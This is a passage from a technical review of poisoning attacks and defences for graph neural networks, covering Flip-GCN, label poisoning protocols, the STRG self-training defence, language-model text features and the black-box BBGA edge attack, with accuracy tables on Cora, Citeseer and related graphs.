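Training on the validation nodes instead requires enough validation labels. The usual robustness split ensures this by making the training and validation sets the same size, but other splits do not. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, list a common split of Cora-ML with 140 training and 500 validation nodes, where the swap would more than triple the number of training labels. The standard split of OGBN-ArXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 nodes, has 90,941 training and 29,799 validation nodes, so the defender would lose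 two-thirds of its training labels.

The defender also needs another way to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If the original training nodes become the new validation set, these choices depend on the most heavily poisoned part of the graph, and a model that scores well there may have adjusted to false neighbours. Zhan and Pei used the official GCN implementation with its own settings, so they had few choices to make, and their results provide little evidence about a defender who tunes the model extensively. Such a defender could hold back some of the validation nodes for tuning, which would leave fewer training labels, or fix the settings and the number of training steps in advance.

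### An attacker who expects the swap

Flip-GCN works against an attacker who knows which nodes are in the training set and believes the defender will use them. An attacker who knows the split and expects the defender to train on the validation nodes can target those instead. A defender who foresees this can go back to the original training nodes, which the attacker can anticipate in turn.

The defender moves second, however, and can toss a coin to decide which of the two sets to train on. If the sets are random and equal in size, and the attacker concentrates on one of them, the attacker guesses right half the time. The defender's expected accuracy on Cora is then halfway between the two rows of the table, or about 76% at a 10% rate and 68% at 20%. This is well below the figures for Flip-GCN, but it holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

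The attacker can avoid guessing which set the defender will train on by treating both as training nodes. The same number of changed edges must then cover twice as many nodes, so the number of changed-edge ends per node falls from about 2.3 to a little over one. In the simplified graph of Li and colleagues' theorem, where a clean node draws 80% of its mixture from its own class, this raises an attacked node's own-class share from about 55% to 65%. Swapping the sets no longer helps the defender, who might as well train on all the labelled nodes. With 20% of the nodes in training, accuracy at a 10% perturbation rate is probably between the 71.62% and 81.27% that Li and colleagues measured with 10% and 30% in training. An attacker who covers the whole graph must spread the budget over ten times as many nodes as the original training set contains.

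If the defender chooses which nodes to label only after receiving the graph, the attacker has no training set to target. After a 10% Metattack aimed at some other set, each node in a random tenth of Cora would be an endpoint of about 0.4 changed edges on average. If the defender already has the labels and only redraws the training nodes from the two labelled sets, the average is about 1.2, because half of the nodes come from the attacked set.

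Zhan and Pei came close to the first of these situations in another experiment, where they redrew the split at random before training each model. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, a version of Metattack raised the GCN's misclassification rate to 22.58%, compared with 21.34% for edges added at random. Standard Metattack, with the training set known and fixed, had raised it to 44.12%. The redrawn split does not explain the whole difference, because the attacker in this experiment also had to use pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm instead of true labels, and could not link papers that shared almost no words. Still, one would expect an attack to do little better than random edges when the attacker does not know which nodes are in the training set.

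### When the attacker changes labels

In label poisoning, the attacker leaves the graph alone and changes the labels of some nodes. This is a realistic worry when labels come from crowd workers or the web, and a few changes can do a lot of damage. Lingam and colleagues took a piece of Cora-ML with 93 nodes and 19 training labels and tried every possible change to a single label. The worst one lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%, averaged over ten splits.

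If the attacker can reach only the training labels, the defender can ignore them and train on the validation labels, as in Flip-GCN. Lingam and colleagues trained a GCN this way for a fixed 200 epochs, with no further set for choosing the model. It reached 85.30% on Cora-ML, 75.62% on Citeseer and 82.40% on PubMed, however badly the attacker had corrupted the training labels. They describe the validation set as 20 labels per class but call it large in the caption above these results, so the number of labels used is a little uncertain.

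They offer this as an argument against the assumption, not as a defence. Training and validation labels usually come from the same source, so an attacker who can corrupt one set can probably corrupt the other. In label poisoning, a clean validation set means one with true labels, a much stronger condition than Flip-GCN needs. The attacker's method in edge poisoning leaves the validation nodes nearly untouched, but in label poisoning the researcher has to forbid the attacker from changing them.

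### How earlier studies tested label poisoning

Previous studies gave the defender this protection, often with far more validation labels than training labels. Lingam and colleagues object that someone with 140 suspect labels and 500 good ones would train on the good ones. In their corrected test, the two sets are the same size and the attacker poisons the whole pool of labels. The defender then splits the pool into training and validation nodes in ten different ways, and they average the results. Drawing the split after the attack doesn't protect the defender here, because the attacker targeted the entire pool. On Cora-ML, removing the clean validation set made every attack they tested more damaging.

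Other practices had made the attacks look stronger than they were. Researchers had chosen equal numbers of nodes from each class, although the classes in these graphs differ in size. Several attacks work by swapping labels between common classes, and a random split gives the model more examples of those classes. Researchers had also left the GCN at default settings chosen for clean labels. When Lingam and colleagues tried just 20 combinations of settings, the MG attack, supposedly the strongest available, did no better than random label changes at poisoning rates of 5% and 15%. They also criticise earlier work for testing only undefended models and for not reporting how much results varied between splits.

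Together, the corrections have a large effect. The table compares a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML under the old and corrected protocols. LafAK is an earlier attack, and Lingam and colleagues designed the other two. One replaces the GCN with a linear model whose best weights can be computed with a formula. The other uses a meta-gradient with respect to labels, whereas Metattack uses one with respect to edges.

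| Attack | 5% of labels, old | 5%, corrected | 20% of labels, old | 20%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | 66.43% | 76.38% | 55.94% | 63.49% |
| Linear surrogate | 66.80% | 76.57% | 49.12% | 55.55% |
| Meta-gradient | 61.80% | 79.80% | 50.30% | 61.60% |

All three attacks do less damage under the corrected protocol, even though it also lets the attacker poison the validation labels. An earlier workshop paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), reports a difference of up to 19.37% on Cora-ML.

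At 5%, the meta-gradient attack goes from the strongest of the three to the weakest, and Lingam and colleagues conclude that it doesn't generalise as well as the linear attack to a defender who tunes and re-splits. Metattack's trouble with Flip-GCN looks similar. In both cases, the attacker differentiates through one training run and gets changes that suit that run, so a defender who trains differently escapes much of the harm.

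### A recent defence with suspect validation labels

Newer work has started to adopt the stricter protocol. In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) use the same splits of Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed and call a clean validation set unrealistic. Their defence, CoLAT, trains a second network to measure how badly each node's label fits its neighbours. In each round, the defender deliberately gives the worst-fitting nodes the label that is least likely under the classifier, then trains the classifier on the resulting labels.

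Bissessur and colleagues use validation performance to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so false validation labels could affect both choices. They don't say outright that they poisoned these labels, but they appear to have done so. A 10% attack on Cora-ML changes 28 labels, which is 10% of the 280 training and validation labels together but 20% of the 140 training labels alone. If they did poison the validation labels, they selected CoLAT's model using partly false labels.

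Under a 10% attack designed by Lingam and colleagues, CoLAT reached 78.79% on Cora-ML, compared with 66.73% for an ordinary GCN. It did so even though the number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, because it restored 10 poisoned labels but gave false labels to 13 nodes that had true ones. Bissessur and colleagues argue that training on shifting false labels makes the classifier less sensitive to any particular set of them. They did not test an attack designed with the second network in mind.

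Even this result is more than six points below the 85.30% that Lingam and colleagues got by training on true labels alone. The experiments differ, and the size of the clean set is uncertain, but the gap suggests that a defender who can get a hundred or so labels checked by hand should do that first.

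## Self-training on nodes the attacker left alone

A defender with no spare true labels can predict some and train on those, which is called self-training. Li, Han and Wu proposed it for GCNs with very few labels in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018). The GCN labels the nodes it is most confident about, then trains further on the enlarged set. Li and colleagues adapted the idea to poisoned graphs in a defence called STRG (Self-Training Robust GCN). It trains on test nodes instead of the original training nodes, because Metattack leaves the test nodes' links mostly alone.

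### How STRG works

The defender trains two models, one after the other:

1. Train a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on the training labels. An MLP is an ordinary neural network, and this one takes each paper's words as input and ignores the links.
2. For each class, take the 80 papers to which the MLP gives the highest probability of belonging to that class, and use the class as their pseudo-label.
3. Train a new GCN on the poisoned graph with these pseudo-labels, and classify the test papers with it.

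The third step uses the usual GCN loss, summed over the chosen papers and their pseudo-labels. Choosing 80 papers per class gives up to 560 on Cora and 480 on Citeseer, more than twice the number of original training papers.

The pseudocode ranks every paper in the graph, although Li and colleagues describe the pseudo-labels as belonging to test nodes. An MLP is usually most confident about the papers it trained on, so unless the defender leaves those papers out of the ranking, many of them will return to the training set with their false links.

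STRG depends on keeping the clean information apart from the poisoned information:

| Information | State after Metattack | Use in STRG |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | True | MLP |
| Words in each paper | Unchanged | MLP and GCN |
| Links of training papers | Heavily poisoned | Ignored by the MLP; reach the GCN only through neighbours |
| Links of test papers | Mostly genuine | GCN |
| Pseudo-labels | Partly wrong, but not because of the attack | GCN |

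The contrast between the two kinds of links holds even with a large budget. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, Li and colleagues counted 79 changes between two training papers, 919 between a training paper and another paper, and 15 elsewhere. On average, about 4.3 changed edges touched each training paper and 0.4 touched each other paper. If four-fifths of the changes are additions, roughly half of an average training paper's links are false, compared with about 8% for the other papers, from which STRG draws its pseudo-labels.

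The first model has to ignore links because the training papers' neighbourhoods are poisoned. A GCN trained on them would learn corrupted weights and then use those weights to label the test papers. Metattack chooses its edges to maximise a GCN's errors on these unlabelled papers, so the second round of training would use pseudo-labels containing errors the attack caused. An attacker who changes only edges cannot alter the MLP's predictions, so the MLP's mistakes are unrelated to the attack.

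The MLP doesn't have to be more accurate than a poisoned GCN for this to work. In Li, Han and Wu's experiments, a network without edges classified 55.9% of nodes correctly. A GCN poisoned at a 20% rate reaches about 60% on Cora, but the splits differ, so the comparison is rough. STRG uses the MLP's most confident predictions, which should be correct more often than its predictions overall. The second GCN then combines them with links that are mostly genuine.

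### Accuracy under Metattack

Li and colleagues tested STRG on Cora and Citeseer with the usual split. The table compares it with an undefended GCN and with STABLE, the same group's earlier defence, which repairs the graph using node representations learned without labels.

| Edges changed | Cora: GCN | Cora: STABLE | Cora: STRG | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: STABLE | Citeseer: STRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
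| 0% | 83.56% | 85.58% | 82.59% | 74.63% | 75.82% | 76.46% |
| 5% | 76.36% | 81.40% | 82.52% | 71.13% | 74.08% | 75.98% |
| 10% | 71.62% | 80.49% | 82.34% | 67.49% | 73.45% | 76.56% |
| 15% | 66.37% | 78.55% | 79.96% | 61.59% | 73.15% | 76.58% |
| 20% | 60.31% | 77.80% | 77.72% | 56.26% | 72.76% | 76.14% |

On Citeseer, Metattack has almost no effect on STRG. At a 20% perturbation rate, STRG's accuracy is 0.3 points lower than on the clean graph, while the GCN loses 18 points. On Cora, STRG is 17 points more accurate than the GCN at the highest rate but still loses about five points, nearly all of them between 10% and 20%. The MLP's pseudo-labels do not depend on the perturbation rate, so this loss must come from false links that reach the second GCN.

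Li and colleagues say that STRG outperforms the other methods, but it doesn't always. At 20% on Cora, STABLE is ahead by 0.08 points, which is well within the variation between runs. On the clean Cora graph, STRG is a point below the ordinary GCN and three below STABLE, and it beats only one of the six models in the comparison. A defender who thinks an attack is unlikely would have to weigh that loss of accuracy. On Citeseer, however, STRG is almost two points more accurate than the GCN even without an attack.

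Training on the validation nodes gives similar accuracy to STRG on Cora. Zhan and Pei's Flip-GCN was a point worse than STRG at a 10% rate and almost three points better at 20%. This comparison is loose because Zhan and Pei's undefended GCN did worse at 20% than Li and colleagues' did. Still, 248 true labels seem to help about as much as 560 predicted ones. A defender could train on both, since STRG does not train on the validation labels, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

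The defender can also keep the original training nodes and clean only their links. Li and colleagues did this with GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. Applied to the whole graph, GNNGuard reached 72.03% accuracy on Cora at a 20% rate. Restricted to the training nodes' links, it reached 75.88%, and its accuracy on the clean graph rose from 78.52% to 82.59%. Filtering the test nodes' links had evidently removed more useful links than false ones. The restricted version scores within two points of STRG on poisoned Cora but almost six points below it on Citeseer, at 70.36%.

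All these results come from attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who spreads the edges to evade STRG will do much less damage, but they infer this from attacks on undefended GCNs.

### Wrong pseudo-labels

STRG avoids poisoned neighbourhoods by training on imperfect labels, which Li and colleagues describe as a trade-off between performance and robustness. They don't report how many of the pseudo-labels are wrong. On clean Cora, a GCN trained entirely on an MLP's pseudo-labels comes within a point of one trained on true labels, which suggests that the errors are tolerable.

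The second model can do better than the model that labelled its training data because it also uses the links. Suppose the MLP mislabels a paper on genetic algorithms that uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The paper's neighbours are still mostly about genetic algorithms, so the GCN computes a mixture of words typical of that topic. Many correctly labelled papers have a similar mixture, so one wrong label has little influence on what the GCN learns. The correction fails if the MLP makes the same mistake throughout a topic, because then the neighbours are mislabelled too.

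The quota of 80 per class also affects the number of errors because the classes in Cora differ in size. A class that makes up 5% of the graph has about 100 test papers, so the MLP would have to find 80 of them among nearly 2,000 to fill the quota without a mistake. A smaller quota would give cleaner labels but fewer of them, and a quota proportional to the MLP's estimate of each class's size would be affected by errors in that estimate.

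Because STRG trains the GCN on test nodes, its training nodes have the same kind of links as the other test nodes. Their vocabulary is less varied, though, because an MLP is most confident about the papers with the most typical words for their class. The GCN therefore gets plenty of easy examples and few borderline ones, so Li and colleagues are only partly right that STRG removes most of the distribution shift.

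### Graphs with weak features or none

The first step fails if the features carry no information about the classes. Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and two classes, has no features. Researchers usually supply an identity matrix instead, which gives each blog its own unique feature. A GCN can use these features because it averages each blog's feature with those of its neighbours.

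An MLP cannot learn to predict the politics of blogs outside its training set, because each blog has its own row of weights in the first layer, and training fits that row only if the blog is in the training set. For every other blog, the row keeps its random starting values, apart from any general shrinkage during training, so the MLP's predictions are uninformative however confident they look. STRG would select 160 blogs and label about half of them wrongly, and a GCN trained on those labels would learn nothing useful.

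Li and colleagues found that Metattack lowers a GCN's accuracy on Polblogs from 95.04% to 70.4% at a 10% perturbation rate. Defenders could still train on the validation nodes, because this requires true labels but not node features, which Polblogs lacks.

Some graphs fall between Polblogs and Citeseer, with features that are informative but weak. As the features get weaker, the MLP makes more mistakes and its confidence becomes a poorer guide to which predictions are right. Having fewer true labels has the same effect, but Metattack also concentrates its edges most when the training set is small, which is the pattern STRG relies on. With 20 labels per class, as in the common split of PubMed, the test nodes would be very clean and the pseudo-labels probably poor.

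### Larger graphs

Li and colleagues expect STRG to scale easily, because an MLP trains much faster than a graph model. The first step adds little computation, and the second is ordinary GCN training. However, they tested STRG only on Cora and Citeseer, so its accuracy on a large graph is unknown.

The standard split of OGBN-ArXiv raises a more serious problem because it puts about 54% of the nodes in the training set and 29% in the test set. With 40 classes and the same quota, STRG would discard the true labels of more than half the nodes and train on at most 3,200 predicted ones. An effective attacker would also target different nodes. When Li and colleagues designed simple attacks for this graph, they aimed them at the test nodes, which are the smaller group. Under such attacks, STRG would move training from lightly attacked nodes to heavily attacked ones.

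So the size of the graph matters less than the share of nodes with labels. A payment network with millions of accounts and a few thousand confirmed fraud cases might suit STRG well, provided the accounts have informative features.

### Better text features

The features in the usual citation graphs are crude. Cora's features record only which words a paper contains, but a language model can turn the paper's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested how much such features help when the graph is poisoned. They combined eight ways of producing embeddings with three graph models and attacked four graphs: Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product network, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. They used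 the usual split and averaged the results of five runs.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, first with simple features and then with the language-model features that did best under attack. On Cora, the best features came from E5-Large, a text-embedding model with about 300 million parameters. On the other three graphs, they came from TAPE, which uses GPT-3.5 to explain each text and then trains a smaller language model on the text and the explanation.

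| Graph | Simple, clean | Simple, poisoned | Language model, clean | Language model, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.02% | 74.60% | 84.41% | 80.60% |
| PubMed | 86.21% | 74.12% | 93.12% | 84.91% |
| Amazon products | 65.95% | 63.78% | 85.85% | 84.26% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.72% | 51.03% | 74.47% | 71.33% |

Ma and colleagues report gains of 8.04% on Cora to 39.78% on Tape-arxiv23, but these are relative to the lower accuracy, and the gains on poisoned graphs range from 6 to about 20 percentage points. Much of that advantage exists before the attack. On the product network, the gap is 19.9 points on the clean graph and 20.5 on the poisoned one, so better text hardly changes how much damage Metattack does. On PubMed, the gap grows from 6.9 points to 10.8, so better text does improve robustness there.

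The attack was also surprisingly weak in these experiments. The GCN with simple features lost 6.4 points on Cora, compared with 23 points at the same rate in Li and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues used the full Cora graph instead of its largest piece, and their GCN has a wider hidden layer, but it isn't clear that either explains such a large gap. Their results may therefore understate how much harm the attack still does when the text is good.

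ModernBert, a language model with about 400 million parameters, beat simple word features on three of the four graphs but not on Cora. On poisoned Cora, the GCN scored 72.39% with ModernBert, two points lower than with the simple features. Ma and colleagues think Cora is too small for fine-tuning a model of that size.

The language models may also have seen the test papers and their topics during their original training. This is plausible for Cora, PubMed and the Amazon products, but much less likely for Tape-arxiv23, whose papers appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The language-model features kept a large advantage on Tape-arxiv23. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on increasing amounts of test data, accuracy rose but the relative loss under attack stayed about the same.

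None of these experiments tests STRG, because every graph model in them still trains on the poisoned training nodes. But one measurement is relevant to STRG's first step, in which an MLP produces pseudo-labels. Ma and colleagues measured how many of the papers with the closest embeddings to a given PubMed paper share its class. The share is 76% with simple features and 93% with E5-Large. This comparison uses only text, as STRG's MLP does, so an MLP given the E5-Large embeddings should produce much cleaner pseudo-labels. Ma and colleagues also suggest that language models could supply pseudo-labels when few true labels are available.

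If text alone separates the classes this well, a defender may not need to rely much on links. GraphSAGE, which keeps each node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, reached 94.13% accuracy on poisoned PubMed with TAPE's features, a relative loss of 0.43%. Ma and colleagues also used embeddings to delete links between papers with dissimilar texts. This raised the GCN's accuracy on poisoned PubMed from 84.91% to 94.23%, above its score on the clean graph, but made almost no difference on Cora with the same features.

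STRG's pseudo-labels rely on text, so an attacker who can only change edges can't corrupt them, but one who can rewrite the training papers can. Ma and colleagues tried typing errors, substituted words and paraphrases, and found these attacks less harmful on their own than changing edges. They could do more harm when combined with edge changes. On PubMed, paraphrasing the training texts as well as running Metattack lowered the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large features from 84.71% to 77.08%.

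### Self-training against evasion attacks

Self-training also appears in research on adversarial training, a different defence that is easy to confuse with it. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model at every training step and adjusts the weights to do well on the altered graph. It is meant to withstand evasion, so the defender starts with a clean graph. Self-training only adds predicted labels and requires no attack during training.

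Researchers have often used the two together. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues write the combination as

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \right\}.$$

The first sum covers the $m$ nodes with true labels and the second covers the other $n-m$ nodes, whose pseudo-labels come from an earlier model $f_{\theta'}$. The maximum is the simulated attack, which replaces the clean graph $G$ with a permitted graph $\tilde{G}$. Removing the maximum and using $G$ instead of $\tilde{G}$ gives plain self-training. Unlike STRG, this version keeps the original training nodes and uses every unlabelled node, not just those with confident pseudo-labels.

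Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training on Cora, using a PGD attack that changed 10% of the edges after training. They compared a normally trained GCN with GCNs that used adversarial training, self-training, or both. Self-training produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Adversarial training added only a little, and without self-training it could even make the GCN less robust. They concluded that the gains Xu and colleagues had reported for adversarial training in 2019 came mostly from self-training.

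They also explain that the gain is partly an artefact of the transductive setting, in which the defender has already seen the clean test nodes and their links before the evasion attack. A defender could store the clean graph and use it in place of the attacker's version, which would give perfect robustness without reducing accuracy. Pseudo-labels indirectly preserve some information from the clean graph, because the earlier model computes them on it. The final model can memorise which words go with which pseudo-label and rely less on links.

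Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a more flexible model, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under attack because it had learned to behave like an MLP. They therefore recommend inductive tests, in which the defender trains without the validation and test nodes.

Lee and Park (2025) follow that recommendation in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* and report self-trained models separately. Their attacker knows the trained model and uses PRBCD, a form of PGD that saves memory by considering only a random sample of node pairs at a time. The table gives accuracy on Cora when the attacker's budget is 25% of the edges at the test nodes. Only a tenth of the nodes are test nodes, so this budget is much smaller than 25% of all edges in the graph.

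| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.9% | 52.7% | 51.7% |
| APPNP | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| GAT | 36.2% | 36.5% | 51.2% |
| GPRGNN | 49.4% | 51.8% | 61.1% |

Self-training helps the GCN by almost six points here, even though the pseudo-labels cannot reveal the test nodes. It also raises clean accuracy from 79.4% to 82.5%. Adversarial training adds nothing for the GCN and almost nothing for APPNP, both of which average over neighbours with fixed weights. It does help GAT and GPRGNN, which learn how to weight different parts of the neighbourhood. The finding that most of the improvement comes from self-training therefore holds for the GCN in the inductive test, but not for every architecture.

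Lee and Park use these models as baselines for their own defence, GPR-GAE, a separate network that learns to undo random changes to the graph and repairs the attacked graph before classification. Against the attack in the table, an ordinary GCN reached 69.7% when GPR-GAE repaired the graph first, and a self-trained GCN reached 69.0%. Self-training is an easy way to improve on an undefended GCN, but it is far from the best available defence against evasion.

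Both studies concern evasion, and neither tests whether self-training helps against poisoning. Their most important assumption is that the defender has a clean graph on which to compute pseudo-labels, which is never true under poisoning. GPR-GAE also needs a clean graph, because it learns to restore the graph it was trained on and would learn to preserve the attacker's edges if that graph were poisoned. STRG does not need one because it computes pseudo-labels from words alone, which an edge attacker cannot change.

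Lee and Park attribute the robustness of self-trained models to better generalisation from more labels, and the second GCN in STRG also trains on more nodes than the original split provides. Some of its gain under Metattack could therefore come from the number of nodes rather than their location. Li and colleagues did not test this by adding the 560 pseudo-labelled papers to Cora's original training set instead of replacing it.

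## An attack that spreads its edges over the whole graph

Flip-GCN and STRG both work because Metattack leaves most of the graph unchanged. Zhan and Pei, who proposed Flip-GCN, also designed an attack without that weakness, the Black-Box Gradient Attack (BBGA). Like Metattack, BBGA chooses edges by meta-gradient, but it looks for edges that do harm regardless of which nodes the defender trains on, so training on the validation nodes instead does not help the defender.

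The attack is black-box, so the attacker has only the graph and the features. Zhan and Pei call BBGA the first black-box graph attack to use gradients, and the first to lower accuracy over the whole graph by changing edges without querying the classifier. *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019) describes an earlier attack, GF-Attack, that also works without access to the labels or the classifier, but Zhan and Pei class it with attacks on chosen nodes.

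### Labels from clustering

BBGA's attacker replaces the true labels that Metattack uses with labels from spectral clustering, which builds a network of similarities between items and cuts it into groups where the connections are weakest. Zhan and Pei choose the clustering settings using the Calinski–Harabasz score, which is high when groups are compact and far apart. The groups have no names, but the attacker only needs to know which papers belong together.

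In their pseudocode, the clustering algorithm takes both the graph and the features as input. The only setting they report, $\gamma = 0.001$, normally controls how quickly similarity falls as two feature vectors become more different, so the groups probably reflect the papers' words more than their citations.

Zhan and Pei consider these labels too inaccurate to use directly for approximating a GCN's gradients. The attacker therefore trains Metattack's simplified GCN on the cluster labels of a random set of nodes. This model averages over neighbours, so it may correct the labels of some papers whose clusters don't match their citations.

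### Five training sets for every edge

The attacker divides all the nodes into $k$ parts. Zhan and Pei use $k = 5$, which puts 497 of Cora's papers in each part. Every part stands for a training set that the defender might use. To choose one edge, the attacker does the following:

1. Give the surrogate fresh random weights and train it on part $V_i$ for $T = 100$ steps, using the pseudo-labels.
2. Measure its error on all the nodes outside $V_i$, against labels predicted by a GCN trained on $V_i$.
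3. Compute the meta-gradient of that error and turn it into a score $S_i(u,v)$ for each pair of nodes, as in Metattack.
4. Repeat these steps for the other parts, so that each pair has $k$ scores, and compute their standard deviation $\sigma_{uv}$.
5. Discard every pair whose standard deviation is at or above the median $\tilde{\sigma}$ for all pairs, and add up the scores of the rest.
6. Add or remove the edge with the highest total that the constraints allow.

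The combined score is therefore

$$S(u,v) = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{k} S_i(u,v) & \text{if } \sigma_{uv} < \tilde{\sigma}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhan and Pei put a minus sign in front of the error in the attack loss and then pick the edge with the highest score. As written, this would select the edge that helps the model most, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.

Suppose the graph had only five candidate pairs, with these invented scores:

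| Pair | Scores on parts 1 to 5 | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 3.52 |
| B | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 0.49 |
| C | 3, −1, 0, 2, −2 | 2 | 1.85 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| E | 4, 0, 3, 0, 2 | 9 | 1.60 |

Pair A has the highest total, but nearly all of it comes from part 1. An edge there would greatly harm a defender who trained on part 1 and hardly affect anyone else, as Metattack's edges do. The median standard deviation is 1.60, so the attacker discards A, C and E and chooses B, which does some harm whichever part the defender trains on.

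The filter measures absolute variation, so it can also reject strong edges. If A scored 20, 24, 16, 22 and 18 instead, its standard deviation would be 2.83 and the attacker would still discard it, although it would do at least eight times as much harm as B on every part. Dividing the standard deviation by the average score would avoid this, but Zhan and Pei do not discuss it.

### No links between papers without common words

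BBGA's attacker also gives up some edges in advance. Defenders often delete links between dissimilar nodes, so Zhan and Pei forbid the attacker to create them. They measure the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard score,

$$J = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that occur in only one of them. The attacker may not link a pair that scores below 0.01.

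This is a mild restriction. Two papers with 20 words each and one word in common score 1/39, or about 0.026. A pair with one shared word falls below the threshold only if the two papers have more than 100 distinct words between them, so for shorter word lists the rule bans only pairs with no words in common.

The restriction is aimed at GCN-Jaccard, a defence that deletes edges with low Jaccard scores before training. Zhan and Pei appear to use the same threshold for attack and defence, in which case GCN-Jaccard removes none of the attacker's new edges. A defender could raise the threshold, but this would also delete more genuine citations. Another option is to compare the papers' meaning with a language model, as Ma and colleagues did, in which case one incidental shared word would not help the attacker much.

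### Computation

Zhan and Pei give the attack's time complexity as $O(kTN^2)$ for a graph with $N$ nodes, because each of the $k$ surrogates trains for $T$ steps and the attacker needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. In their pseudocode, the attacker repeats this computation for each edge it changes, so the formula covers only one change and the whole attack takes $\Delta$ times as long. Changing 20% of Cora's edges takes about 507,000 training steps, five times as many as Metattack.

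Spectral clustering adds $O(N^3)$ time, but the attacker does it only once. By this count, which ignores constant factors, clustering on Cora takes about as much computation as choosing five edges. Zhan and Pei suggest faster clustering as a way to attack larger graphs, but memory would still be a problem. A full table of gradients for OGBN-ArXiv's 169,343 nodes would have 29 billion entries and take up more than 100 gigabytes.

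### Damage to an undefended GCN

Zhan and Pei tested BBGA on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML. They ran each experiment ten times and drew a new random split each time before training the defender's model. These experiments also cover Flip-GCN without a separate test.

They compared BBGA with three simpler attacks. One adds random edges. Another, DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), randomly adds edges between nodes of different classes and removes edges within a class. The third is Metattack with its surrogate trained on the first of the five parts. DICE and Metattack used cluster labels, and the similarity rule applied to all three attacks. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate for each share of edges changed.

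| Graph | Attack | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | BBGA | 23.90% | 28.98% | 33.48% | 37.12% |
| Cora | Metattack, no true labels | 22.58% | 26.82% | 28.88% | 32.71% |
| Cora | DICE, no true labels | 21.42% | 25.69% | 29.43% | 33.14% |
| Cora | Random edges | 21.34% | 25.77% | 28.43% | 32.73% |
| Citeseer | BBGA | 29.44% | 32.17% | 35.69% | 39.46% |
| Citeseer | Metattack, no true labels | 27.19% | 30.55% | 32.59% | 36.70% |
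| Citeseer | DICE, no true labels | 27.92% | 30.85% | 33.91% | 37.22% |
| Citeseer | Random edges | 27.25% | 29.96% | 32.12% | 33.68% |
| Cora-ML | BBGA | 30.29% | 45.10% | 52.69% | 60.36% |
| Cora-ML | Metattack, no true labels | 28.07% | 36.81% | 42.96% | 46.92% |
| Cora-ML | DICE, no true labels | 25.81% | 34.10% | 42.27% | 55.77% |
| Cora-ML | Random edges | 24.79% | 30.78% | 40.74% | 47.74% |

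BBGA does the most damage throughout, but on Cora it beats random edges by only 2.6 points at a 20% rate and 4.4 points at 80%. The margins on Citeseer are similar. These differences are probably not chance, given ten runs and standard deviations between one and two points, but they are small next to the damage that random edges do. Yoon and colleagues measured 83.6% accuracy for a GCN on clean Cora. From that baseline, random edges raise the error by 4.9 points at the 20% rate and BBGA raises it by 7.5, so an attacker could get about two-thirds of BBGA's effect with random edges alone.

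BBGA does better on Cora-ML, where it beats random edges by 5.5 points at 20% and 14.3 at 40%. The results also vary more there. At 80%, BBGA leads DICE by 4.6 points, and both have standard deviations of about five points. Zhan and Pei write that BBGA beats the other attacks by 20% in several settings, but that figure is relative to BBGA's own error rate.

The perturbation rates are also very high. An 80% rate on Cora means 4,055 edge changes to a graph that began with 5,069 edges. If the attacker only adds edges, 44% of the citations in the poisoned graph are false, and a defender would probably notice that the number of edges had nearly doubled.

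### How much the missing labels cost

Another experiment in the journal version suggests that poor labels limit BBGA. Zhan and Pei gave DICE the true labels and did not impose the similarity rule. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, the GCN's error was 25.0% under DICE and 23.9% under BBGA. DICE therefore did slightly more damage by picking edges between topics at random than BBGA did by computing five meta-gradients per edge with only clusters in place of true labels.

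With cluster labels and the similarity rule, DICE was no better than random edges at this rate. The main reason is probably that the clusters match Cora's topics poorly, though Zhan and Pei do not report how well they match. The similarity rule probably matters less, because random edges caused an error of 21.5% without it and 21.3% with it, although the rule may weaken DICE more than it weakens random edges. On Cora-ML, DICE beat random edges at most rates even with cluster labels, so the clusters may be better there, which would also help to explain BBGA's larger margins.

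### Results against defences

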